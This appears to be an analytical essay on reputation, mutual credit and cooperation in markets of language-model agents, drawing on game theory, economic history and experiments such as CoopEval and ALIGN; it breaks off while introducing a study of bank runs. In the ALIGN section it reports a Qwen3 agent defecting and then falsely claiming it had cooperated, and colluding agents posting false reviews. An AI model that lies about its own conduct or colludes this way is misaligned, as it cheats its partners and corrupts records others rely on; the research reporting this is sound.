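Standing rules avoid the problem by taking the recipient's reputation into account. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare several rules, including these three:

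| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging both belong to the "leading eight", a group of norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified by a systematic search. Each norm combines a rule for how to act with a rule for how to judge others' actions. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what the eight have in common. Good agents help one another and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good agent becomes bad, a good agent may refuse a bad one without penalty, and a bad agent can become good again by helping a good one. The norms differ on whether a good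 agent that helps a bad one stays good (two options) and on how to judge a bad agent that meets another bad agent (four options), which gives eight combinations.

These norms can tolerate a good deal of error as long as everyone sees the same reputations. Suppose a fraction μ of judgments are wrong. An agent that helps a good partner then gets a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, while one that refuses gets it by mistake with probability μ. Glynatsi and colleagues show that under rules like simple standing and stern judging, a good reputation is worth exactly b in the long run. Helping is therefore worthwhile if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 5 and c = 2, judgments could be wrong up to 30% of the time before agents lost their reason to help, although nearly a third of agents would then have an undeserved bad reputation.

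A debt ledger avoids part of the image-scoring problem. It records broken promises, so an agent that declines to lend to a defaulter gets no mark. But suppose the cleaner delivers a useless file and the company withholds its $4. The ledger shows an overdue debt, just as it would if the file had been good and the company had refused to pay. To treat the company fairly, a reader needs to know why it didn't pay.

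Standing rules also need a lot of information. Whether the cleaner's refusal was justified depends on the company's standing, which depends on the standing of those the company refused, and so on back through the whole history. Clark and colleagues therefore looked for cases where a count of each agent's own defaults is enough. Each agent in their model deals only with partners whose count is below some limit. If the limit is too low, recording errors eventually disqualify nearly everyone. If it is too high, an agent with a clean record can cheat several times before others refuse to deal with it.

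A suitable limit on the simple count exists only in some two-sided trades, where cheating is much more tempting against a cheat than against an honest partner. Take the profit from an honest trade as one unit. Let g be the extra gain from cheating an honest partner, and l the loss from being honest with a cheat. Cooperation requires g < l/(1 + l). If g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, g is below the required 0.71, and up to 71% of agents can go on cooperating when they live long and errors are rare. In a two-sided donation game with b = 5 and c = 2, g and l are both 0.67. The simple count fails there because g would have to be below 0.4.

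### When readers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that, in effect, a central authority updates each reputation and the whole population adopts its verdict. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) instead let agents form their own opinions from what they happened to see, with occasional mistakes. Most of the leading eight strategies then failed to evolve, and those that did couldn't sustain full cooperation.

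Disagreements about reputation spread. Suppose one agent misreads a record and wrongly thinks the cleaner is bad. If the map seller then helps the cleaner, most observers see help given to a good agent, but under stern judging the mistaken observer marks the map seller as bad too. The mistaken observer now disagrees with the others about two agents, and will also judge the map seller's future partners differently.

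Murase and Hilbe proved a stronger result. If agents' opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm of the kind they study is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to keep out every rival strategy. An agent deciding whether to refuse a defaulter needs to predict whether observers will consider the refusal justified, but when opinions are independent, it can't infer theirs from its own. It does best to ignore its own opinion and help everyone if a good reputation is worth more than what it gives up by helping, or nobody if it isn't. Cooperation is easier to sustain when opinions are more closely aligned, for example because agents watch the same events or gossip about them.

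This is probably the best theoretical argument for a shared ledger. Agents that read the same entries start from the same facts, which removes one large source of disagreement. But to agree, they must also interpret the entries the same way. Readers of the ERC-8004 registry do their own scoring, so two careful readers could still reach opposite verdicts on one agent. A common scoring rule would bring their opinions closer together, but it would give power to whoever writes it, and a wrong entry would then hurt an agent's reputation with everyone who uses the rule.

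The Hypersyn and Cycles ledger designs hide most balances, so an agent's future partners may never learn that it defaulted. This moves the market closer to private observation, where the incentive to pay is weakest. A ledger could perhaps publish defaults while hiding ordinary debts.

### Money as a simple kind of record

Money has long let people trade with strangers whose past they know nothing about. *Money is Memory* (1996, published in a journal in 1998), by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota, compares economies that have money with economies that have "memory". Money is an object in fixed supply that nobody wants for its own sake or uses to make anything. Memory means that each agent knows the full history of everyone it has dealt with, directly or through others. In both economies, nobody can commit to keeping a promise.

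Kocherlakota proves that any allocation of goods achievable with money is also achievable with memory. Intuitively, a coin is evidence that its holder, or someone who passed it on, once did something for somebody. Agents with a full record could replace coins with an imaginary balance for each agent. They would raise the balance when that agent sells, lower it when that agent buys, and refuse to serve anyone whose balance is too low. The result would look much like a mutual credit ledger with a credit limit of zero.

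The reverse doesn't always hold, because money carries less information than a full record. An empty wallet doesn't show whether its owner never worked or worked hard and had bad luck. With a full record, other agents could help the unlucky owner and refuse the one who never worked. Kocherlakota therefore describes money as a primitive form of memory.

His theorem depends on the record being complete and correct, but real ledgers may be incomplete or wrong. If the cleaner can read only one of the two ledgers on which the company has borrowed, it may lend to a company already deep in debt. It wouldn't have this problem with money, because $4 in stablecoins is worth the same whoever pays it. Money can therefore support trades that a partial record can't, which may help explain why agents that buy from strangers today mostly pay at once.

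A record that agents can forge is worse than an incomplete one. If two agents with the same owner can record favours that never happened, they can use them to claim help from everyone else. Limited supply protects money from this kind of abuse, but nothing naturally limits how many favours agents can invent.

### What medieval merchants relied on

Some economic historians have argued that medieval merchants managed long-distance trade through reputation, without strong states to enforce their contracts. In 1989 Avner Greif described the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the 11th century and hired one another as agents in distant ports. They exchanged news by letter, and by Greif's account no member would hire an agent who had cheated any other member. Members who cheated a known cheat weren't considered cheats themselves. This resembles the rule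 in simple standing that refusing a bad agent doesn't harm one's reputation.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, also economic historians, dispute Greif's account and argue that the traders used courts as well. Greif has defended his reading. Even if he is right, the traders had an advantage that most software agents lack, because their community was hard to join and a cheat couldn't return as a stranger.

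Milgrom and colleagues asked what happens when a community grows too large for everyone to hear who has cheated. Their example was the Champagne fairs, which were central to European trade in the late 12th and early 13th centuries. In their model, a "law merchant" sells information and settles disputes. Before a trade, each party pays a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one party then cheats, the victim can pay C to bring a complaint. The law merchant investigates and may order the cheat to pay damages, J. No one can force the cheat to pay, but an unpaid judgment stays on the cheat's record, and honest traders refuse to deal with anyone who has one.

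A trader can complain only if it paid to check records beforehand. This gives each trader a private reason to check, which also protects everyone else. The damages must be high enough to deter cheating and make a complaint worthwhile, but low enough that a cheat would rather pay than lose its future trade. If δ is the discount factor, Q is the fee for the check, and an honest trade earns one unit before the fee, paying damages can cost the cheat at most (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). In one example, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Traders stay honest in this example if δ is at least 0.9.

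Even with a record, traders in this model still depend on an honest intermediary, the law merchant, who is paid to keep records and judge disputes. The traders' boycott replaces the intermediary only in enforcing payment. Milgrom and colleagues show that the prospect of losing business can stop a law merchant from extorting money from honest traders by threatening to report false judgments. They found it harder to stop one from taking bribes to hide a real judgment, since the cheat and the law merchant both gain.

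The real fairs seem to have relied on authority even more than the model does. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there. A column reposted by Naked Capitalism as *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) says the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues more broadly that historians have shown the usual story of a separate merchants' law to be a myth. Milgrom and colleagues themselves note that the fairs controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating. Their mathematics doesn't depend on the history, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants' records and boycotts were enough without public courts.

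Under this model, agents would probably find judging disputes the hardest part of the law merchant to copy. Looking up a record could cost an agent almost nothing, so Q might be close to zero, but judging a dispute is still expensive. If an honest trade earns five cents and δ is 0.9, a cheat will pay at most 45 cents in damages to clear its name, so no victim would spend more than that on a complaint. Even if δ is 0.99, the limit is only $4.95.

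## Whether language-model agents cooperate when shown records

The conditions in the previous section apply to agents that choose whichever action benefits them most. Language models might not do this. They learned from human writing, so they may keep promises out of habit, cheat when honesty would benefit them more, or misread an accurate record. Researchers have begun to test this by having models play simple games for points.

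Much of this work starts from Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024). Their agents played a donation game with changing partners, and each new generation could learn from the previous generation's most successful agents. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a limited number of rounds, so helping wasn't an equilibrium, and that the results depended on a favourable start. Each model also played only with copies of itself.

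Later models cooperate less when nothing rewards them for it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six systems play four one-off games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but self-interested players defect (take the selfish option). GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The other five systems nearly always defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning. So if a market's agents are recent models told to maximise their own earnings, the market has to make cooperation more profitable than defection.

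### Reputation against three alternatives

CoopEval, which appeared at ICML 2026, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The first of the four games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers set prices and gain by undercutting each other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, which then decides whether to share the proceeds, so this game is the closest of the four to paying a stranger in advance.

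Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- With repetition, the same players met again and again, and could see their last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent could see its new partner's last three rounds. A deeper version also showed the earlier rounds of that partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn.
- With mediation, players could hand their move to a program whose rules they had voted on, for example to cooperate only if everyone else handed over their move too.
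- With contracts, players voted on payments to one another that depended on what each of them did.

Scores run from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The trust game column shows points on the same scale.

| Mechanism | All four games | Trust game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.321 | 0.67 | Not tested |
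| Reputation, deeper history | 0.227 | 0.43 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.78 | 0.999 |

Reputation had the lowest average score of the four, but its scores varied widely between games. When agents were shown the partner's own history, it scored 0.67 in the trust game, 0.41 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.17 in the public goods game and 0.04 in the Traveler's Dilemma. Its score in the trust game, the one most like buying from a stranger, was not far below that of contracts.

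The agents had a good reason to cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point. If later partners respond by defecting for the three rounds in which the offence is visible, the defector loses 1 point in each. Because each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points, which is more than the 1 point gained.

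The models often failed to use the records in this way. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism, and never mentioned reciprocity. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Timing may explain part of this gap, because only first-round partners had no history, and by later rounds some players had already defected. Even so, agents in a working reputation system should cooperate with a partner that has just cooperated at least as often as with a newcomer.

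Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation is harder for a model to understand than contracts or mediation. A contract states what each action will now earn, and mediation leaves only the choice of whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, guess what it implies about the partner and decide how to respond. This would explain why the deeper history did worse, even though it contains what an agent needs to tell a justified refusal from cheating.

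Tewolde warns against treating the ranking as final, since the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism and gave agents no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can support full cooperation, but their main proof uses a standing rule and assumes agents can see the whole history. Agents in the study could see only three rounds, so they couldn't always apply such a rule correctly.

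In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the score under reputation from 0.54 to 0.32. This seems to contradict the theory, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring may be partly responsible. Each run had a fixed length, and rounds that were less likely to be reached counted for less. The first round therefore made up about 30% of the score when the chance of another round was 70%, but little more than 10% when it was 90%. If cooperation fades during a run, the score will be lower at 90% even if the agents behave identically at both settings.

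The last column of the table shows what might happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, gave larger shares to those that did better. With no mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared because the others exploited it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated with one another spread, and scores rose to nearly 1.

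This simulation doesn't work for reputation because it needs a fixed payoff for each combination of models, and under reputation an agent's payoff also depends on whom it and its partners have met before. The encouraging result about selection therefore doesn't cover the mechanism that matters most for shared records. In the public goods game with reputation, the two Gemini versions were the least likely to free-ride in the first round, yet they earned the least, about 1.01 points per round when the partner's own history was visible. Qwen3-30B, which free-rode more, earned 1.22. This gives some cause for concern, because users who picked models by their earnings in that game would have favoured Qwen3-30B over the Gemini versions.

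### Gossip in place of raw histories

Zhu and colleagues' experiments, also presented at ICML 2026, produced results much more favourable to reputation. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient of a decision posts a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Posting is free, and every agent can read all earlier messages before it acts.

In the main test, nine copies of one model played a donation game in which helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. Their prompts described the game as continuing indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, but it stopped after 36 rounds, when every pair had met once. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors helped. In two other versions, recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, and the agents had an agreed meaning for these signals in just one of the two. In another version, donors could post their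 own account of what they had done.

| Model | No messages | Gossip | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Gossip and donors' own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 |
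| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 |

Gossip made every model more cooperative. Zhu and colleagues conclude that bare signals can't fully replace it. That holds for the bottom four models in their table, but the top four cooperated at least as much with a signal of 0 or 1, provided every agent knew what it meant. Without an agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation rate fell from 99% to 20%. One o4-mini donor reasoned that nobody could rely on signals with no settled interpretation, so it defected by keeping its unit. The top four models' results are encouraging for debt ledgers, whose entries are more like a 0 or 1 than like gossip. "Paid" and "overdue" have fairly obvious meanings, though agents would still need to agree on what to do about an overdue debt.

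Letting donors describe their own conduct sharply reduced cooperation in some groups, from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 and from 69% to zero for Qwen3. One Qwen3 donor defected, claimed to have cooperated, and reasoned that future partners might not know whom to believe. Groups that behaved this way earned little or nothing. DeepSeek's reasoning version cooperated and reported honestly every time.

The strongest models also responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping can benefit the helper only if the discount factor is at least 0.2. At 0.1, DeepSeek's reasoning version never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At 0.5, they helped 80% and 97% of the time, respectively. When the prompts gave a fixed last round, neither helped more than 2% of the time, even with gossip. GPT-4o mini nearly always helped in all these conditions, so its cooperation is weak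 evidence that the record was working.

Zhu and colleagues also built a market closer to the data cleaner's, with six sellers and six buyers. A seller could make a good product at a cost of 1 or a poor one at no cost. A buyer could choose a standard product for 1, a customised one for 3, or neither, and then post a review. With DeepSeek's reasoning version, reviews raised the share of good products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%, and both sides earned more. With Kimi K2, reviews raised the share of good products from 26% to 99%, but buyers apparently didn't trust sellers enough to reward the improvement. They chose the customised product only 38% of the time, and sellers' average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

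In another test, an investor could send money to a partner, much like making an unsecured loan. The money tripled on the way, and the partner decided how much to return. Without gossip, investors using DeepSeek's reasoning version sent nothing. With gossip, they sent 70% of their money on average, and partners returned 47% of the tripled sum, well above the third that an investor needs to break even. Kimi K2 sent nothing in either case.

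ALIGN also worked fairly well against uncooperative agents. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as bad reports accumulated. They then added two colluding agents that defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones. This defence depends on experience, and a buyer that is new to a market, or that faces thirty colluders instead of two, has much less evidence for judging which messages are false.

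Even ordinary agents sometimes posted false messages. A Gemini agent publicly thanked a donor that had just refused to help, and a Qwen3 agent condemned one that had helped. Cooperation continued despite a few such errors, but a permanent ledger would wrongly record the second donor as having defaulted.

*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that combines gossip with explicit scores. Its agents update one another's scores after each encounter or piece of gossip, and use the scores to decide whether to keep a connection. This is closer to a real market, where an agent that distrusts a seller can go elsewhere. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the experiments included altruistic agents from the start. The experiments therefore don't show whether self-interested agents would begin cooperating on their own.

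### Why the two verdicts differ

ALIGN's agents had far more to gain from a good reputation than CoopEval's. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the partner 2, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the discount factor (the weight of the next round relative to the current one) is at least 0.5. It was 0.8. In ALIGN's donation game, the threshold was 0.2 and the discount factor was 0.99, which left a wide margin for mistakes.

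The studies also grouped their agents differently. ALIGN's main results come from groups of copies of the same model, which probably interpret a message in the same way. CoopEval mixed different models, including GPT-4o, which sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Under reputation, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Punishing a defector therefore damaged the punisher's own record, as it does under image scoring, and in a mixed group a single unpredictable agent can start a chain of these defections.

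ALIGN's agents also got more help in interpreting the record than CoopEval's. Later partners could learn from a critical message that a donor had behaved badly, while CoopEval's agents saw only a list of moves and points. The main ALIGN prompts also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Removing that explanation made no difference to DeepSeek's reasoning model, but in a two-sided version of the game it cut Kimi K2's cooperation from 70% to 14%.

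No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across both designs. The best clue is the test with 0s and 1s, where an agreed meaning alone moved o4-mini from 20% to 99%. This suggests that much of CoopEval's poor result for reputation came from the lack of a shared rule for judging histories, and that its agents might do considerably better with one. We still don't know whether a rule would be enough in a mixed population, such as a market of strangers' agents.

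### When a longer record does harm

A shared ledger could hold years of history, but showing agents more of it can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play the same four types of game as CoopEval for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten.

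In one steep decline, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 92% when it could see two rounds to 21% when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues think that an early defection provokes retaliation, both stay visible for many rounds, and each new decision responds to a history that looks increasingly hostile. When only two rounds are visible, those early moves soon drop out of view.

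One experiment tested whether long prompts were confusing the models by keeping the length the same and replacing the real history with an invented one full of cooperation. Much of the cooperation came back. Another experiment trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training examples.

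These players always faced the same partners, which were copies of the same model, so the study doesn't directly test reputation among strangers. It is still relevant to how a ledger presents its contents. If the cleaner's agent reads 80 raw entries about the bicycle company, it may give one old dispute too much weight. A short summary, or a rule that old defaults expire, might lead to better decisions. But if a record covers only the last three rounds, an agent can cheat, behave well for three rounds and have a clean record again.

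### From game points to real debts

No published experiment seems to compare self-interested agents with and without an explicit ledger of what each owes the others. CoopEval showed agents past moves, and ALIGN showed them opinions about past moves. The closest thing to a ledger is in ALIGN's donation game, where donors could see how many units the recipient held. Helping costs 1 unit and being helped brings 5, so this number reveals how often the recipient has given and received help. For example, a recipient that has gained 13 units since the start must have received help three times and given it twice, because no agent had more than four turns to give. Even without gossip, a donor could in principle have rewarded recipients that had helped others, but the reasoning models refused to help every time. A mutual credit balance would be easier to read, because helping raises it, whereas in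 this game helping makes an agent poorer.

An experiment with real debts would also need higher stakes. The models played for points, with no principal to lose money or complain. CoopEval's repeated games lasted 15 rounds and ALIGN's donation games 36, which is too short to catch an agent that repays small debts for months to default on a large one. No agent could leave and return under a new name. The victims also always knew what had happened to them. ALIGN's buyers learned a product's true quality as soon as they bought it, while the bicycle company might need weeks to notice that its file was missing rows.

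The players were also unusually alike. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models. Cooperation levels differed widely across the nine models they tried, and they chose the one whose group results looked most human. In one network of 625 players, its average cooperation rate was 29%, against 37% for people. But its players varied much less, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points against 17 for people. Agents in a real market will have different instructions, tools and owners even when they run on the same model, so they may vary more than a group of copies and find it harder to settle on one way of reading a record.

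The absence of outside enforcement could bias the results in either direction. Real agents may meet their obligations more reliably than these did, because companies that deploy agents can face lawsuits or lose customers, and few would instruct an agent to care only about its own points. But in CoopEval, the game transferred the points automatically once every player had signed a contract, so nobody could refuse. Agents belonging to two strangers lack that guarantee.

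## Defaults, hoarding and runs

If agents can't be forced to pay their debts, some will leave the market without paying. A mutual credit system spreads the resulting loss over all its members, while in a credit network the loss falls on whoever lent to the defaulter. Trade can stall even when everyone is honest, if members save instead of spending or lenders all want their money back at the same time.

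### Who pays for a default

Suppose the bicycle company's agent belongs to a mutual credit system with ten members and disappears with a balance of −30. Before it left, some members held a total of 90 in credit and the others owed 90, including the agent's 30. The remaining debts total 60. If the operator does nothing, trade can continue and members may not notice for some time. But once the other debtors have worked off what they owe, 30 credits remain that nobody needs to earn, and whoever holds them bears the loss.

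The operator could divide the loss instead. It could cancel a third of every positive balance, so that a cleaner with 12 credits would keep 8. Or it could charge each of the nine remaining members 3.33 credits, including those that never dealt with the company. A reserve fund would avoid both, but if a 1% fee on trades paid for it, members would have to trade 3,000 credits to cover this one default.

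Spreading the loss protects each member but gives it little reason to be careful. In a system of 1,000 members with equal charges, an agent that sells work worth 30 credits to a buyer it suspects of planning to vanish gains 30 credits and later pays about 0.03 toward the loss. Someone else, usually the operator, therefore has to check buyers.

Lenders in a credit network have a strong reason to check borrowers, but a default can still spread beyond the lender that misjudged the borrower. Suppose the company buys $6 of data cleaning on credit through the map seller and disappears, leaving the map seller to pay the cleaner. If the map seller has only $2 and no work coming in, it pays the cleaner $2 and defaults on the other $4. The cleaner loses that $4 because of a company it never agreed to lend to. The loss is within the limit the cleaner set for the map seller, but the cleaner set that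 limit without accounting for whom the map seller was lending to.

### Who did the work in human systems

WIR, a Swiss network that dates from 1934, has the longest record of mutual credit. *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability* (Stodder, 2009) describes it as the world's largest and oldest exchange based solely on a private form of money. In 2003 it had more than 77,000 members, mostly small firms and households, and a turnover of 1.65 billion WIR credits. Members price goods in these credits, which nominally equal Swiss francs but can't be redeemed for them. Payment in credits is final, so a seller keeps them if the buyer later defaults.

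WIR's bank assesses borrowers, sets each member's overdraft limit individually, and freezes the credit of persistent defaulters. Stodder notes that it has at times lent too freely, which caused inflation in its credits. According to WIR Bank's annual financial report, *Finanzbericht Geschäftsjahr 2025*, the bank normally requires a mortgage as security and makes unsecured loans only as exceptions, to solvent companies and public bodies. It also has about 639 million francs of its own capital to absorb losses. These lending terms and this capital also cover the bank's ordinary business in francs, but they suggest that WIR's long survival is poor evidence that credit can work without a trusted intermediary.

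WIR seems to help most when ordinary money is short. Using data from 1948 to 2003, Stodder found that when Swiss output grew one percentage point less, WIR turnover grew about 0.75 points more the next year, other things being equal. The year after that, it grew about half a point less, so some of the effect may be a shift in timing. On most measures, the link was stronger before 1973, when the bank banned members from selling credits for francs at a discount, though the world economy was also changing in many other ways. Stodder and Lietaer (2016), in *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits*, confirmed the general pattern across industries. In recessions, larger firms build up bigger WIR balances, while smaller firms spend theirs faster.

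This benefit matters less to an agent whose principal can easily give it dollars. Credit that works only inside one network also tends to be worth less than cash. Stodder compared 20 used cars on sale for WIR with similar cars in Britain and found the WIR prices 47% higher on average. The sample was small and the cars were in different countries, but sellers apparently wanted compensation for accepting money with fewer uses.

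Other networks also depend on people to manage credit. The company behind Sardex, the Sardinian network, admits businesses and sets their credit limits. Its brokers help members in debt find customers and members in credit find something to buy. Local exchange trading schemes are usually much smaller, and volunteers keep the accounts. Many have no strict credit limit and instead let members see one another's balances, so the pressure to repay comes mainly from neighbours. That pressure would be hard to reproduce among agents whose principals have never met.

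### When everyone tries to save

In the 1970s, the Capitol Hill Baby-Sitting Co-op in Washington ran into trouble even though its members were honest. Parents paid one another in scrip, a private currency of coupons each worth half an hour of baby-sitting. Many couples wanted to save coupons for future evenings out, so they went out less and offered to baby-sit more. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so the more they all tried to save, the fewer chances they had to earn. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977), written by two former members, first presented the co-op as a miniature economy, and the economist Paul Krugman later made the story famous.

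The organisers first told couples to go out at least once every six months, which didn't work. They then issued more coupons, and couples started going out again. Later they issued so many that most couples felt rich and few wanted to baby-sit. The co-op's constitution fixed the price at one coupon per half hour, so couples couldn't attract a sitter by offering more. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) traces the original shortage to "contractionary fiscal policy", meaning the co-op collected more coupons from members than it spent. The organisers never handled dollars and the parents did the baby-sitting, but everyone depended on the organisers' judgement about how many coupons to issue.

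Members of a mutual credit system can create credit when they need it, without waiting for someone else to spend, but only until they reach their credit limits. Hoarding can therefore still stop trade, although Ramabaja argues that nobody can hoard mutual credit because every credit has a matching debt. Suppose three agents each have a credit limit of 10, and one of them, a cleaner, sells 10 worth of work to each of the others and buys nothing. Both of the others are now at −10, so they can't buy from the cleaner or from each other, and all trade stops until the cleaner spends. A cap on positive balances would have stopped the cleaner from selling so much, but it would also have prevented work that the cleaner was willing to do.

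WIR members have come to hold their credits longer. The average credit changed hands about 2.8 times in 1993 but only 2.1 times in 2003, based on WIR's turnover divided by its outstanding credit.

### How much credit is too much

A mutual credit system that gives each member a credit limit of 10 works much like a scrip system that gives each member ten coupons and forbids debt. A balance of zero corresponds to holding ten coupons, and a balance of −10 to holding none. The theory of scrip is therefore also useful for setting credit limits.

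Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, model a market in which one randomly chosen agent at a time wants a job done. It must have a coupon to pay for the job, and the price is always one coupon. Agents able to do the work decide whether to volunteer, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The buyer gains more from the job than the worker gives up by doing it.

Each agent has to decide when it has saved enough. Earning a coupon takes effort now, but the coupon helps only when the agent would otherwise have run out. The more coupons it already has, the later that will be, and the less another one is worth to it today. A sensible agent therefore follows a threshold strategy, volunteering only while it has fewer than k coupons. For example, suppose a job raises the buyer's utility by 1 and lowers the worker's by 0.08, and agents value each period 3% less than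 the one before. An agent that knew when it would run out would benefit from earning an extra coupon only if that was within about 83 periods. A companion paper, *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), proves that an equilibrium exists in which everyone uses a threshold.

Requests fail mainly because the buyer has no coupons. If all agents are alike, stop working once they hold nine coupons, and hold 4.5 on average, the model implies that every balance from zero to nine is equally common, so one request in ten fails. Issuing more coupons lowers this share, but agents then take longer to run out, so they stop working at a lower balance. With fewer volunteers, anyone who does want work finds it easily and needs even less in reserve, so the balance at which agents stop working falls further. Kash and colleagues prove that beyond some critical average number of coupons per agent, the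 only equilibrium is one in which nobody works and coupons buy nothing. The best supply is just below the point where the system crashes, so issuing slightly too many coupons can crash it.

Several kinds of unusual behaviour move the crash point:

- **Hoarders** work however many coupons they have. This takes coupons out of use and leaves other agents short, so the operator should issue more. Hoarders also prevent a crash, because someone is always willing to work.
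- **Altruists** work for nothing, which has the same effect as adding coupons. A few make everyone better off. But in one example, in which each agent can do 1% of jobs and a job is worth ten times its cost, about 1,145 altruists are enough to make everyone else stop working, however large the system is. A developer that gives away a service to attract customers could have a similar effect on a market of agents.
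- **Sybil identities** give their owner more chances of being picked for work. Suppose an agent with a threshold of five can earn coupons only half as fast as it wants to spend them. It can pay for 49% of its requests. With one fake identity this rises to 83%, and with three to 98%, so even a modest cost per identity can discourage large numbers of them. But as more agents create fake identities, honest agents get less work and have more reason to do the same.
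- **Colluders** share their coupons, so a member that runs out can use another's. They work less often as a result, which leaves more work for others, and usually everyone gains. This favourable result depends on the model, in which prices are fixed, workers always do the job properly and there are no ratings to fake.

The operator can easily misjudge how many coupons to issue. One simulated system crashed when the average holding reached somewhere between 10.25 and 10.5 coupons. When a fifth of the agents each added one fake identity, it crashed at 9.5, an average that had been close to ideal without the fakes. An operator that mistook the fakes for new members and issued more coupons would make the problem worse.

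Kash and colleagues suggest that newcomers should start with no coupons, so that nobody gains by leaving and rejoining. The equivalent in mutual credit is a credit limit of zero, which means new agents must sell before they can buy. A higher limit would let them spend up to it and leave in debt.

The crash also depends on fixed prices. Kash and colleagues expect that if sellers could raise prices, extra coupons would cause inflation instead. Agents that set their own prices in dollars are therefore at less risk than members of a closed system that pays a fixed number of credits per task.

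### Runs among language-model agents

A run can start even when every lender is acting sensibly. A bank that has lent out most of its deposits can pay a few depositors immediately, but not all. Each depositor is safe if the others stay, but wants to withdraw first if they are going to leave. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested how language models handle this kind of problem by running seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in a new set of three simulated games called FRAIL.

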